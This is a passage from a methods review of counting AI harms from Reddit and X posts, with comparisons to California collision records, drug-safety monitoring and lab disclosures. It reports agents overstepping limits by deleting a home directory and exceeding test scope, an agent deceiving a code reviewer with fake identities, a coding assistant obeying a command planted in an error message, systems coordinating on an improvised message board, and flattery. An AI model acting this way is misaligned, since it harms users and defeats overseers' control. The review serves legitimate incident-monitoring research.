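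| | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, about AI harm | 35 | 1 |
| Posts in the corpus | 574,761 | 5,179,744 |
| Implied number about AI harm | 402,000 | 104,000 |

corpus recall ≈ 402,000 ÷ (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.80

Even the recall estimate of 0.80 is rough, because it depends on a single missed post. With one miss in 50 rejected posts, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, which means between 2,600 and 550,000 missed posts and a recall between 0.99 and 0.42. If the researchers had checked 1,000 rejected posts and found the same miss rate, with 20 misses, the interval for recall would have been about 0.72 to 0.86. These estimates don't cover posts outside the 1,000 subreddits, which the researchers didn't run through the filter.

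The precision of 0.70 implies that about 172,000 of the kept posts don't concern AI harm. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to catch unusual descriptions of harm and expected the later sorting to remove the irrelevant posts. But only 21,629 posts ended up in the "Other" category, so most of the false positives presumably received a harm label.

Researchers who study app reviews face the same difficulty with unread material. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) searched about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps for reports of hallucination. They used keywords to narrow these to 20,000, then ranked those by further signals such as wording, angry tone and low star ratings. Two researchers read the 1,000 highest-ranked reviews and confirmed 350. Massenon and colleagues put the prevalence among the 20,000 at about 1.75% (350 ÷ 20,000). This is correct only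 if none of the 19,000 unread reviews reports a hallucination, so it is better read as a minimum.

### Building the categories

Gemini gave each kept Reddit post six codes: who was harmed, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how serious the author thought the harm was, and what type of data and which AI capability were involved. It then summarized the post in two or three sentences. People checked 94 of the codes and found that 81% to 100% were right for five of the six features, though with only 8 to 26 examples of each. Only 67% were right for who was using the AI, because posters often leave this unclear. In a separate check of 100 summaries, 93 described a harm that was in the post and 96 included the main harm.

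The categories came from the summaries, in three steps:

1. Gemini extracted short concepts from each summary, such as "API token leaks" or "black box user experience". There were 4.89 per post on average and 1.6 million in all.
2. It merged concepts with the same meaning, 200 at a time. Two further rounds of merging left about 43,000.
3. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts behind them and gave the top 20,000 to Gemini in a single prompt, with instructions to arrange them into categories of two to eight subcategories each. Gemini also wrote a definition for each subcategory, covering its causes, its effects and its boundary with neighbouring ones.

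(The 1.6 million doesn't quite fit. At 4.89 per post, 575,000 posts would yield 2.8 million concepts. The figure matches a separate run on 12 months of data, with about 327,000 posts, and probably comes from there.)

Rowe and colleagues describe this as entirely bottom-up because they gave the model no existing list of harms to fill in. That is mostly fair, but prior ideas could still influence the results. The researchers drew on the categories of the AI Incident Database and the OECD when designing the six codes, which Gemini used when writing the summaries. Gemini's training data presumably also included many AI risk taxonomies. The researchers acknowledge that using a model for such work introduces the model's biases, and that they can't tell how human analysts would have divided up the same posts.

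A more practical problem is that only the 20,000 most common concepts influenced the categories. A new kind of harm with only a handful of posts would probably be among the 23,000 concepts left out, even though such posts are some of the most interesting for an early-warning system.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, instead had a language model sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots into seven ready-made categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as "safe", "fair" and "privacy-enhanced". The model chose the right category for 87% of 200 hand-coded entries. A fixed list makes studies easier to compare, but a post from someone mourning a chatbot that a company has withdrawn has to go under "safe" or nowhere, and it would not be visible in the totals. Li and colleagues partly made up for this by also grouping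 the more detailed risk descriptions by similarity.

Rowe and colleagues compared the Reddit categories with the 24 types of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy based on expert literature, to check for obvious gaps. Two researchers judged that the Reddit list fully covered 13 types, partly covered 8 and missed 3: environmental harm, concentration of power, and AI welfare and rights. Reddit users post about these three, but too rarely to produce a category. The Reddit list also includes several harms with no close equivalent in MIT's, such as unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers and the burden on employees whose managers adopt AI too early. The comparison used only names and definitions, so it doesn't show whether posts were sorted into the right categories.

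Two researchers checked the labels on 60 posts and judged 89.2% of the labels correct. Before discussion they agreed only 72% of the time, so the right answer was often debatable. They found at least one correct label on every post, which is odd because if 30% of the kept posts don't concern AI harm, about 18 of the 60 should have had no correct harm label. The most likely explanation is that some categories are so broad that almost any complaint fits them.

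### What people posted about

A post could belong to several categories, so the shares below add up to far more than 100%.

| Category | Posts | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% | Minor annoyances (99,458) |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | 16% | Ignored instructions (32,427) |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% | Anxiety about AI (40,959) |
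| Glitches and outages | 80,345 | 14% | Bugs and crashes (37,746) |
| Platform governance | 77,704 | 14% | Excessive censorship (24,513) |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 | 13% | Exposure of personal data (36,045) |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% | Gig-work algorithms (34,023) |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | 11% | Job losses (24,336) |
| Agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% | Smart-device faults (23,241) |
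| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% | Deepfakes (14,929) |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2% | Prompt injection (3,493) |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | 2% | Imitation of artists (5,847) |

Frustration is the largest category by far, and its largest subcategory covers annoyances defined as doing little damage. Some of these posts also describe more serious harm, since someone whose account an AI system wrongly closed is likely to be frustrated too. But Rowe and colleagues say that many are routine usability complaints, which would not qualify for an incident database.

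In over 70% of posts, the author was the person harmed. This partly explains why environmental damage and concentration of power are rare in the data, because few people can trace either to a particular AI tool and say how it harmed them. It also means that the data rely heavily on the experiences of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

Posts about grief show the clearest changes over time. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, are from people upset that a company withdrew or altered an AI companion, and they are concentrated in August 2025 and February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives the dates of the relevant events. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026. Smaller peaks occurred when Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, restricted users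 under 18 in October 2025 and phased out old models in April and May 2026.

The reaction to GPT-4o also appeared on X, where Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found 1,482 distinct English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 alone, which two researchers coded by hand. This is good evidence that Reddit data can show a widely felt event within days. It is an easy test, though, because OpenAI had announced the change and everyone involved knew what had caused their distress.

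Posts about runaway agents, which take actions the user never approved or get stuck in endless loops, rose steeply in early 2026. There were 8,933 over the whole period. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. In a related case, a coding assistant hit an installation error and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the computer. The rise coincided with the spread of OpenClaw and of a feature that lets Claude operate a user's computer, so many more agents were in use. Without a count of agents or tasks, nobody can tell from these data whether each agent became more or less likely to run away.

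A second Reddit study gives the trend some independent support. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 posts from eight subreddits about AI tools over the same 18 months. They did not choose the subreddits by how much harm people were reporting there in mid-2026, so their trends should be free of that bias. Among the failures they found, the share in which an agent ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early rose by 0.6 percentage points a month, while the share in which it ignored instructions or departed from a plan fell from 31% to 21%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them longer tasks, which offer more opportunity to waste time and money. But these are shares of all reported failures, so the share of one kind can rise because people report another kind less often.

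### Why a theme is not a count of incidents

The privacy category includes both probable incidents and fears that one might happen. In one post, a programmer asked a coding agent about their own project, and it produced access keys and internal web addresses that seemed to belong to somebody else. That is a probable incident. In another, a person who had used a chatbot as a therapist had since deleted the account and was terrified that the conversations would leak or that the police would see them. Nothing has leaked in that case, although the fear is real and a company might want to explain its deletion policy better. The 36,045 posts about exposure of personal data therefore can't be treated as a count of actual exposures.

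None of the six codes records whether the harm had already happened, or when. The researchers also did not try to identify posts about the same event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged such posts in the X study, whereas the Reddit study merged concepts from posts about different events if they described the same kind of problem. If ten people each lost a different database, the X method would count ten incidents, while the Reddit method would group their posts under one theme. If ten people discussed one famous deletion, the X method would count one incident, but all ten posts would count towards the Reddit theme.

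The grief posts are even harder to convert into a count of incidents. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o could count as one incident that affected thousands of people, as thousands of separate injuries, or as no incident at all, if disappointment at losing a product isn't an injury to health. The number of posts also can't be treated as the number of people affected. Wu describes #keep4o as an organised movement, and a committed supporter may have posted dozens of times.

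Mittal and colleagues used a much stricter definition than the Google and Edinburgh team, excluding general complaints, outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent. That left 4,367 posts, under 3% of the total. Some posts described more than one failure, so the total number of failures was 6,623. Their classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66 on 95 hand-labelled posts. Because the classifier had already flagged 70 of those 95 posts, recall over the full collection could be well below 0.66.

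Some complaints are too vague to count under any definition. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), which analysed reviews of the companion app Replika, found 317 complaints of harassment, 39.6% of those analysed, without enough detail to place them in a specific pattern. These reviews are still useful evidence that users have a problem with the chatbot's sexual behaviour, but they can't be matched to a date, a conversation or each other.

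A record of individual cases contains much more information. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed accounts that people had submitted to a support group through an online form. Of the 237 accounts, 185 remained after they removed duplicates and responses with too little detail. Pairs of clinicians coded each report for delusions, hospital admission, job loss and other features. The date when the harm began was given in 86 reports, and four mentioned a death by suicide. The Reddit subcategory for severe mental health crises has 5,393 posts, about 29 times the number of reports in the study, but there is no comparable way to establish how many people were in crisis or what happened to them. The clinicians could not verify their cases either, and their agreement on whether delusions were present was only moderate.

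About half of the 185 accounts came from relatives, partners and friends. Their accounts reported a loss of insight more often than first-hand accounts did, by 38 percentage points. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, although relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases. If the first explanation is right, data made up mostly of first-person complaints will be weakest for this kind of harm.

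Rowe and colleagues call their taxonomy a scouting tool and treat posts as partial, noisy traces of harm. They don't claim to count incidents. For scouting, a recall of 0.80, or even 0.42, may be good enough. Losing half the relevant posts would halve a count of incidents, but a theme with 8,000 such posts would still be obvious, unless the filter lost one kind of post much more than others.

The size of a theme may not show how common the harm is, even relative to other harms. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users of AI agents short scenarios based on their 23 types of failure and asked whether each had happened to them. The ranking of failures by frequency on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking by the share of users who had experienced them (0.031, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the failures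 on Reddit, yet 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. None of the 73 mentioned flattery unprompted when asked at the start for an example of an agent letting them down.

Only 14 to 17 people in the survey rated each type of failure. Samples this small add noise, which pushes the correlation towards zero, and with only 23 types the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.4. The survey also asked whether a failure had ever happened, while Reddit posts reflect how often it happens and how annoying it is. An agent that spends a month's budget overnight is more worth posting about than one that says "great question" too often. Still, if post counts tracked experience at all closely, even a survey this small should have shown some sign of it.

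## Testing counts from posts against independent records

A count that misses most incidents can still show whether they are becoming more common, as long as it misses about the same share every month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues rely on this when they use their X data to track rises and falls. They found 65 scheming-related incidents from 12 October to 12 November 2025 and 319 from 9 February to 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. The rise is almost certainly not due to chance (the p-value is about 5 in a trillion), but a significance test can't show whether more incidents happened or a larger share of them reached the researchers.

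### What the baselines rule out

The researchers compared this growth with two larger groups of posts.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with an AI term and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |
| Posts that passed the pre-screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |

If the only change had been that X became busier, the search caught a larger share of all posts, or people became more hostile to AI, the three rows should have grown by similar amounts. These explanations can account for a factor of perhaps 1.7, which leaves a factor of 2.9 that they don't explain.

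The baselines are much less useful for tracking the posting habits of people whose AI systems misbehaved, because those people wrote only a tiny share of the posts. If they had been three times as likely to post in the first month, the number of detected incidents would have tripled from 65, but the total of 31,159 posts would have risen by only about 130, or 0.4%.

Posting habits probably did change. The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer and the one that deleted Summer Yue's emails both became famous in February 2026. Readers who then recognised the same failures in their own agents were probably more likely to post about them than they would have been in October.

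The evidence attached to posts may also have improved. Most accepted incidents only just reached the threshold of 5, so if users began posting whole logs instead of single cropped replies, some cases that would once have scored 4 would now count. A shift from chatbots to coding agents could have the same effect, since agents usually leave a written record of their commands.

There were also more agents. OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, which can run teams of agents, followed in February. The effects of changes in use, posting habits and evidence on the count multiply. If agents performed twice as many tasks, affected users became 1.75 times as likely to post and the search became 1.4 times as likely to accept a post, the count would be 2 × 1.75 × 1.4 = 4.9 times as high, even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. These three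 factors are invented for illustration, but none seems implausibly large for that winter.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise, and that their method cannot reliably track changes in a model's propensity to scheme. They are more hopeful about tracking prevalence, the total number of incidents. Prevalence is easier to track because additional incidents caused by growth in the number of agents count toward it and need no correction. Changes in posting habits would still distort the estimate.

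False positives might make the growth look smaller than it was. If Claude wrongly accepted a steady 0.1% of pre-screened posts and none of these merged with another, about 31 of the first 65 incidents would be spurious but only 53 of the last 319. Genuine incidents would then have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266. The first month also gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, because Claude accepted only about 0.2% of the posts it read that month, rightly or wrongly. If the error rate stayed the same, no more than about two-fifths of the 895 posts accepted in the whole study can be spurious. That assumption would fail if there was a wave of fake posts in early 2026.

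### The record in July 2026

The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this work, counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The News International's headline, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), was typical. But the original study had found 319 incidents in its last 32 days, or 10.0 a day, slightly more than July's 9.9.

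The record daily rate was for the 30 days to 7 August, not the calendar month of July. IT之家 reports that the Observatory found 338 incidents in those 30 days, or 11.3 a day, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

The running total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. IT之家's headline and The News International both assign all of these to 2026, but the text of the Chinese article gives the figure as everything identified so far. If that is right, and the total includes the study's 698 incidents, subtraction gives a rough history:

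| Period | Incidents | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 13 November – 8 February | 314 | 88 | 3.6 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 32 | 10.0 |
| 13 March – 31 May, plus 1–9 August | 502 | 89 | 5.6 |
| June | 158 | 30 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 31 | 9.9 |

The fourth row combines two periods because the published figures do not separate them. If early August averaged about 11 a day, spring averaged about 5, so the count roughly halved after its March peak and recovered in July. The phrase "nearly double June" is accurate, but June's count was low.

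The counts may have fallen in spring because agents behaved better for a while, or because the excitement about OpenClaw wore off and people stopped posting about failures that no longer surprised them. The counts are consistent with both explanations. It seems unlikely that people halved their use of AI agents between March and June 2026.

Chance can't explain the change from June to July. If incidents are independent, the difference between two such months should vary by about 22 either way, and the actual difference was 148. The evidence that the new peak is a record is much weaker. Thirty days at March's peak rate would produce about 315 incidents, only 23 fewer than the 338 in the new peak, and chance variation in that difference is about 26. Picking the highest 30-day window also tends to select one in which chance raised the count.

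A change in the counting could have contributed too. Press accounts of the August figures mention no change in search terms, scoring model or threshold, but they do not rule one out. The March peak of 10.5 a day is close to the study's 10.0 for a slightly earlier window, which suggests that the Observatory's method had changed little by then. It could have had good reasons to change the method later. New AI models need new search terms, and a better scoring model might accept posts that the old one rejected. The Observatory could easily check this by running its current system on a sample of posts from October 2025. Accounts also differ on the starting date. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) says that monitoring began in November, but the study's data start on 12 October.

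The Observatory's researchers also say that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe deception and conflict with users' intentions. A proportion is a better statistic than a total because growth in the number of agents or X users raises both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect cancels out. But the proportion would also rise if people grew used to minor disobedience and stopped posting about it. The Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

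### News reports against compulsory collision reports

To check whether a record follows real events, researchers need a second record that does not depend on publicity. California has one for self-driving cars because companies that test them on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and the number of miles driven autonomously each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the DMV's collisions with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the news.

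The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so the news count accounts for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which suggests that slow reporting was not the main reason for the weak correlation.

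The researchers then gave every month in each series one of six labels that they had adapted from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The labels run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and each suggests a different response by regulators. The two series got the same label in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of the measure used in the X study, is therefore close to zero:

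κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A regulator who relied on the news record would therefore have chosen the wrong phase in most months. A statistical search also found five large, abrupt changes in the number of collisions in the DMV series, but only two of them appeared in the news series. One of the three that did not was in April 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing.

These results are bad for news-based counts, though not quite as bad as they look. The labels could not match in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents and the DMV always had some. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, or a third. (The paper gives the comparison as 85 months long, but its stated dates span only 74.) Small numbers also limit the correlation. The database averages about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month. If the true number of collisions typically varies by 60% around its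 average, even a random sample of that size would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with it. The correlation for the news-based count was lower than that.

The DMV aims to record every collision, even a scraped bumper, whereas journalists look for serious or strange ones, so their reports may track serious crashes better than crashes overall. The database's series also includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which the researchers excluded only in a later part of their analysis.

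In that later part, the researchers ask whether people who know the industry could do better with the same news reports. They picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's departure after an incident in October 2023. They conclude that a knowledgeable person can make "grounded declarations" of risk from incident data. This is a weak test, because they already knew the history of the industry. It does suggest that the news record has a more modest use in showing that a company has started operating somewhere or that something has gone badly wrong.

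### Why the denominator changes the answer

Self-driving incidents can also be compared with mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of these incidents in the database was almost flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the incidents. They may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are compatible with either safer cars or no change. If the true rate were constant, a trend at least this steep would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

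The number of reported incidents can stay flat while the risk falls, or rise while the risk stays flat. Similarly, the OECD notes on its incidents monitor website that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share still doesn't measure danger, because its denominator is how much journalists write about AI.

Dividing incident counts by a poor estimate of use can even create a trend. Nobody knows how many people use deepfake software, so Abraham and colleagues estimated its use from the "stars" that eight projects had received on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like to bookmark them. The raw number of deepfake incidents rose sharply in 2023, but after the researchers adjusted for stars and Google searches, the jump appeared in March 2022. They link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion,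 but both tools came out in 2023. A more likely explanation is that the projects had few stars in 2022, so a handful of incidents looked large by comparison.

The California comparison tests counts from news reports, and counts from posts on X might be more reliable. The Observatory finds about as many incidents in a few hours as the database adds self-driving incidents in a typical month, so small numbers are much less of a problem. Posts also avoid the delay before an editor adds an entry, which averaged 170 days for self-driving incidents. But both kinds of count share a more basic weakness. The chance of an incident becoming public can change from month to month, and you can't tell from the count alone whether it has.

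Nobody can repeat the test for coding agents, because companies don't have to report every file their agents wrongly delete or how many tasks the agents perform. A researcher could repeat it for robotaxis by searching X for posts about collisions in California and comparing them with the DMV's reports, month by month and collision by collision. The matches could also be used in capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many collisions are missing from both lists.

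### The test from drug safety

Drug regulators have already tested social-media posts against an established reporting system. Web-RADR, a European project, tested whether posts could reveal side effects still unknown to regulators. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) compared millions of Twitter and Facebook posts with reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. The posts and reports dated from March 2012 to March 2015. Each post mentioned at least one of 75 drugs, and software extracted the side effects from the text.

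They had no count of how many people took each drug. One of the standard methods they used avoids this problem by comparing drugs with each other:

proportional reporting ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the side effect) ÷ (the same share for all other drugs)

If 6% of posts about one drug mention hair loss, compared with 2% of posts about other drugs, the ratio is 3. When more people take the drug, posts about all its side effects increase, so the ratio stays roughly the same. AI researchers could use the same method to check whether an unusually large share of complaints about one coding agent mention deleted files.

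The main test set contained 200 real safety signals, mixed with pairs of drugs and side effects that had no known link. A method that ranked every real signal above every false one would score 1, and random ranking would score about 0.5. Twitter and Facebook posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53, depending on the method, so they did about as well as chance. VigiBase did only moderately better, scoring between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, the posts flagged 31 of the 200 signals before regulators or companies had identified them, compared with 66 for VigiBase.

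VigiBase probably had an advantage because many known signals are first identified through official reports. The software of that time was also poor at recognising side effects described in casual language, and current language models should miss far fewer of these posts. Better software would still miss cases where people don't know what caused the harm, such as a patient who never connects a headache with a new pill or a rejected job applicant who never hears of the algorithm.

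In Web-RADR's *Recommendations for the Use of Social Media in Pharmacovigilance*, van Stekelenborg, Ellenius and colleagues (2019) advised against general monitoring but suggested that posts could be useful in a few areas, such as the misuse of medicines and their use during pregnancy. By analogy, an AI monitor might work well for coding agents and badly for hiring software, and a single accuracy figure for the whole system would hide the difference.

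### Episodes inside the laboratories

AI companies have much better information than anyone searching X, because they can examine their own logs. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in unexpected ways, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relates. It is tempting to divide this by the Observatory's 1,664 incidents and conclude that X reveals less than a tenth of the problem. The two numbers count different things, as do several others from the same summer:

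| Source of the count | Number | What counts as one | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory, to 9 August | 1,664 | An event that a user posted on X | None |
| OECD monitor, for July | 1 | An event in the news | None |
| AI companies, September | Tens of thousands | An episode under investigation | Not published |
| Anthropic's review | 3 | Unauthorised access to real systems | 141,006 test runs |
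| UK AI Security Institute | 19 | An unsanctioned action | 122 test runs |

The 1 is not a misprint: the OECD filed the Observatory's whole July total as a single entry.

An episode in a company's log need not have harmed or inconvenienced anyone. It may have happened during training or testing, and it may turn out on investigation to be innocent. One fault can also produce thousands of episodes if thousands of copies of a model run the same task. The News International mentions about 700 OpenAI systems that formed an informal "collective" and communicated through an improvised message board. A company could count that as 700 episodes or as one, while the Observatory would count it as one incident at most.

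Many laboratory episodes have no user who could post about them. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents had exceeded their permitted scope during cybersecurity tests. Lowenstein's *For the General Counsel*, a law firm's briefing, says that none of these events appears to have occurred in ordinary commercial use. At the Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a reviewer to approve it. The attempt failed, and a search of X would probably never have found it. Staff found out because their general security monitoring flagged traffic on Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, according to Holistic AI (2026).

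The last two rows of the table have denominators, but their rates can't be compared. Anthropic found 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. The Institute found 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, so one run in 12 was affected. The Institute's rate is almost 4,000 times Anthropic's, but Anthropic counted only break-ins to real infrastructure. The Institute counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, and it tested models with their safety filters off on two cybersecurity challenges, as Willison explains. Neither rate applies to ordinary tasks, such as tidying a folder.

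The companies' data would be more useful for checking the Observatory if they covered ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that without access to such data, nobody can tell how many incidents their method misses, and the Observatory has called on companies to monitor and disclose serious cases. Even a monthly figure for the number of tasks agents perform would help. If that number had doubled between June and July 2026, growth in use would be enough to explain the rise from 158 incidents to 306.

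## Where platforms reach and whom they miss

Incident counts are harder to compare between countries than between months. The share of people on X hardly changes from June to July, but it is nearly thirty times as high in Japan as in India. Within a country, some groups use X and Reddit far more than others, so a monitor will detect more of the incidents that affect them.

### How many people use X

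X's advertising tools show advertisers roughly how many accounts they can reach in each country. DataReportal's *X Users, Stats, Data & Trends* (2026) collects these figures. In October 2026 they came to 433 million accounts worldwide, including 77.3 million in the United States, 54.8 million in Japan and 22.9 million in India. International comparisons usually rely on these figures because they cover so many countries. But they count accounts, and one person may have several, while other accounts are fake or belong to businesses or pets. Statista's *X (formerly Twitter) advertising reach rate in the Asia-Pacific region* shows that in January 2024 X reported it could reach about 110% of Singapore's adults, and 10 million people in China, where the government blocks the site.

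X occasionally discloses its user numbers. SpaceX, now X's parent company, stated in a May 2026 share-sale filing that X and its chatbot Grok had 550 million monthly users combined, according to Digital Applied's *X Platform Statistics 2026* (2026). Grok had 117 million, so X alone had between 433 and 550 million, depending on how many people use both. These totals can be used to check other sources, but not to compare countries such as Japan and India.

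Surveys count people rather than accounts, and the best of them are the most trustworthy source on platform use. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults online, by post and by phone between January and June 2026, and 18% said they ever used X. That is about 49 million adults, 28 million fewer than X's advertising figure for the country. The United States has only about 21 million people aged 13 to 17, too few to make up the difference, so several million of the accounts are probably duplicates, organisations or fakes.

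Commercial surveys give much higher numbers. Low (2026) reproduces data from GWI, a market-research company, in which 30.9% of American internet users use X. Search Engine Land cites a survey in which 29.1% of internet users worldwide had used X in the past month, while X's advertising reach is only 7.0% of internet users. The survey result would mean well over a billion users, at least twice as many as X reports. Such surveys usually recruit people online, and these people probably use more platforms than average.

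X's audience also seems to be shrinking. Its advertising reach fell by 124 million accounts, or 22.3%, in the year to October 2026. Some of these may be fake accounts that X deleted, but Pew's estimate of the share of American adults who use X also fell, from 21% in 2025 to 18% in 2026, which is more than sampling error would usually produce. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) had already described the 2025 survey as showing that users were leaving X. All of the drop in advertising reach came before July 2026, and reach rose by only 0.2% from July to October. Audience growth therefore probably doesn't explain the record number of incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory found around that time.

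Figures for Reddit are scarcer. Rowe and colleagues cite 450 million weekly users from 180 countries. Meltwater's *Digital 2026* ranks the United States first for Reddit use, at 32.7% of internet users aged 16 and over. Pew puts the share of American adults who use Reddit at 25%.

### Who uses X and Reddit in the United States

Pew's survey also gives the share of each group that uses the two platforms:

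| | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 40% |
| Ages 30–49 | 20% | 35% |
| Ages 50–64 | 17% | 18% |
| Ages 65 and over | 7% | 6% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
| Women | 14% | 23% |
| High school or less | 14% | 12% |
| College graduates | 22% | 36% |
| Income under $30,000 | 14% | 16% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 24% | 36% |
| Urban | 21% | 27% |
| Rural | 14% | 16% |

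The biggest differences are by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 7% use X and 59% use Facebook. If most victims of cloned-voice phone scams are over 65, the share of victims who use X is probably much closer to 7% than to the overall rate of 18%. A researcher who used 18% would assume that more than twice as many victims use X as actually do. Adding Reddit wouldn't help much, because only 6% of this age group use it and many of them may also use X.

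Education makes a larger difference on Reddit than on X. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who never went beyond high school, but only 1.6 times as likely to use X. The gap between men and women is larger on X. Pew found a gap of only four percentage points on Reddit among American adults, although Rowe and colleagues describe the site's users as disproportionately male. Men may still write more of the posts, since Pew asked only whether people use the site, and many users read without posting.

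Less well-off groups sometimes use a platform more. For example, 25% of Black adults use X, compared with 16% of white adults. Most publicly known wrongful arrests from face-recognition errors in the United States have involved Black people, so X may cover the victims of this harm better than the population as a whole.

Pew publishes no figures by occupation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that X users tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, but offer no data. This is very unlikely to be true of the tens of millions of Americans who use X, but it is much more plausible for the small minority who post screenshots of AI agents, which is the group that matters for the X study.

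Detailed surveys are harder to find outside the United States, but X's advertising tools estimate the sex of its audience. Women make up 37.5% of it worldwide, 43.0% in Eastern Asia and only 20.3% in Southern Asia. If India is typical of its region, X has about 4.6 million female users there, or roughly one Indian woman in 150. A monitor that covers only X would miss almost all pornographic deepfakes of Indian women unless someone other than the victim posted about them.

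### Conversations on other platforms

X is a minor platform in India. Reuters reported in January 2026 that about 500 million people there use YouTube, 481 million Instagram and 403 million Facebook. All three figures come from DataReportal, because Alphabet and Meta, which own the platforms, don't officially disclose numbers for individual countries. YouTube's figure is 22 times X's. YouTube and Instagram are also the most important networks for India's independent creators, according to the Reuters Institute. A creator who loses money to an AI scam may well describe it in a video in Hindi or Tamil. To find that video, a monitor would have to transcribe speech in many languages, which costs far more than searching text.

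Chinese users mostly complain on domestic platforms such as Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Outsiders can read many of these complaints, but they need Chinese search terms, and censors may already have removed the most embarrassing posts. Telegram is popular in much of Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Outsiders can read its public channels but not its private groups. X has only 553,000 accounts in all of Central Asia, according to its own tools.

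WhatsApp is the hardest platform to monitor. It encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, so a warning about a cloned voice in a family group will never appear in any search. Researchers can read these messages only if group members choose to share them, which is no longer passive monitoring. Even in the United States, where WhatsApp is less dominant than in many countries, 33% of adults use it, almost twice as many as use X. Among Hispanic adults, 56% use WhatsApp and 20% use X.

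We Are Social estimates that more than 2 billion people are still offline and so use no platform at all. Few of them will have trouble with a coding agent, but an algorithm can still reject their loan application or match their face to a suspect's.

### AI use compared with X use

Countries with few X users also have fewer AI users, but AI use differs much less between countries than X use does, so low X penetration still matters. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans and 17.6% of working-age Indians used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The American rate is 1.8 times the Indian rate, compared with about 14 times for X.

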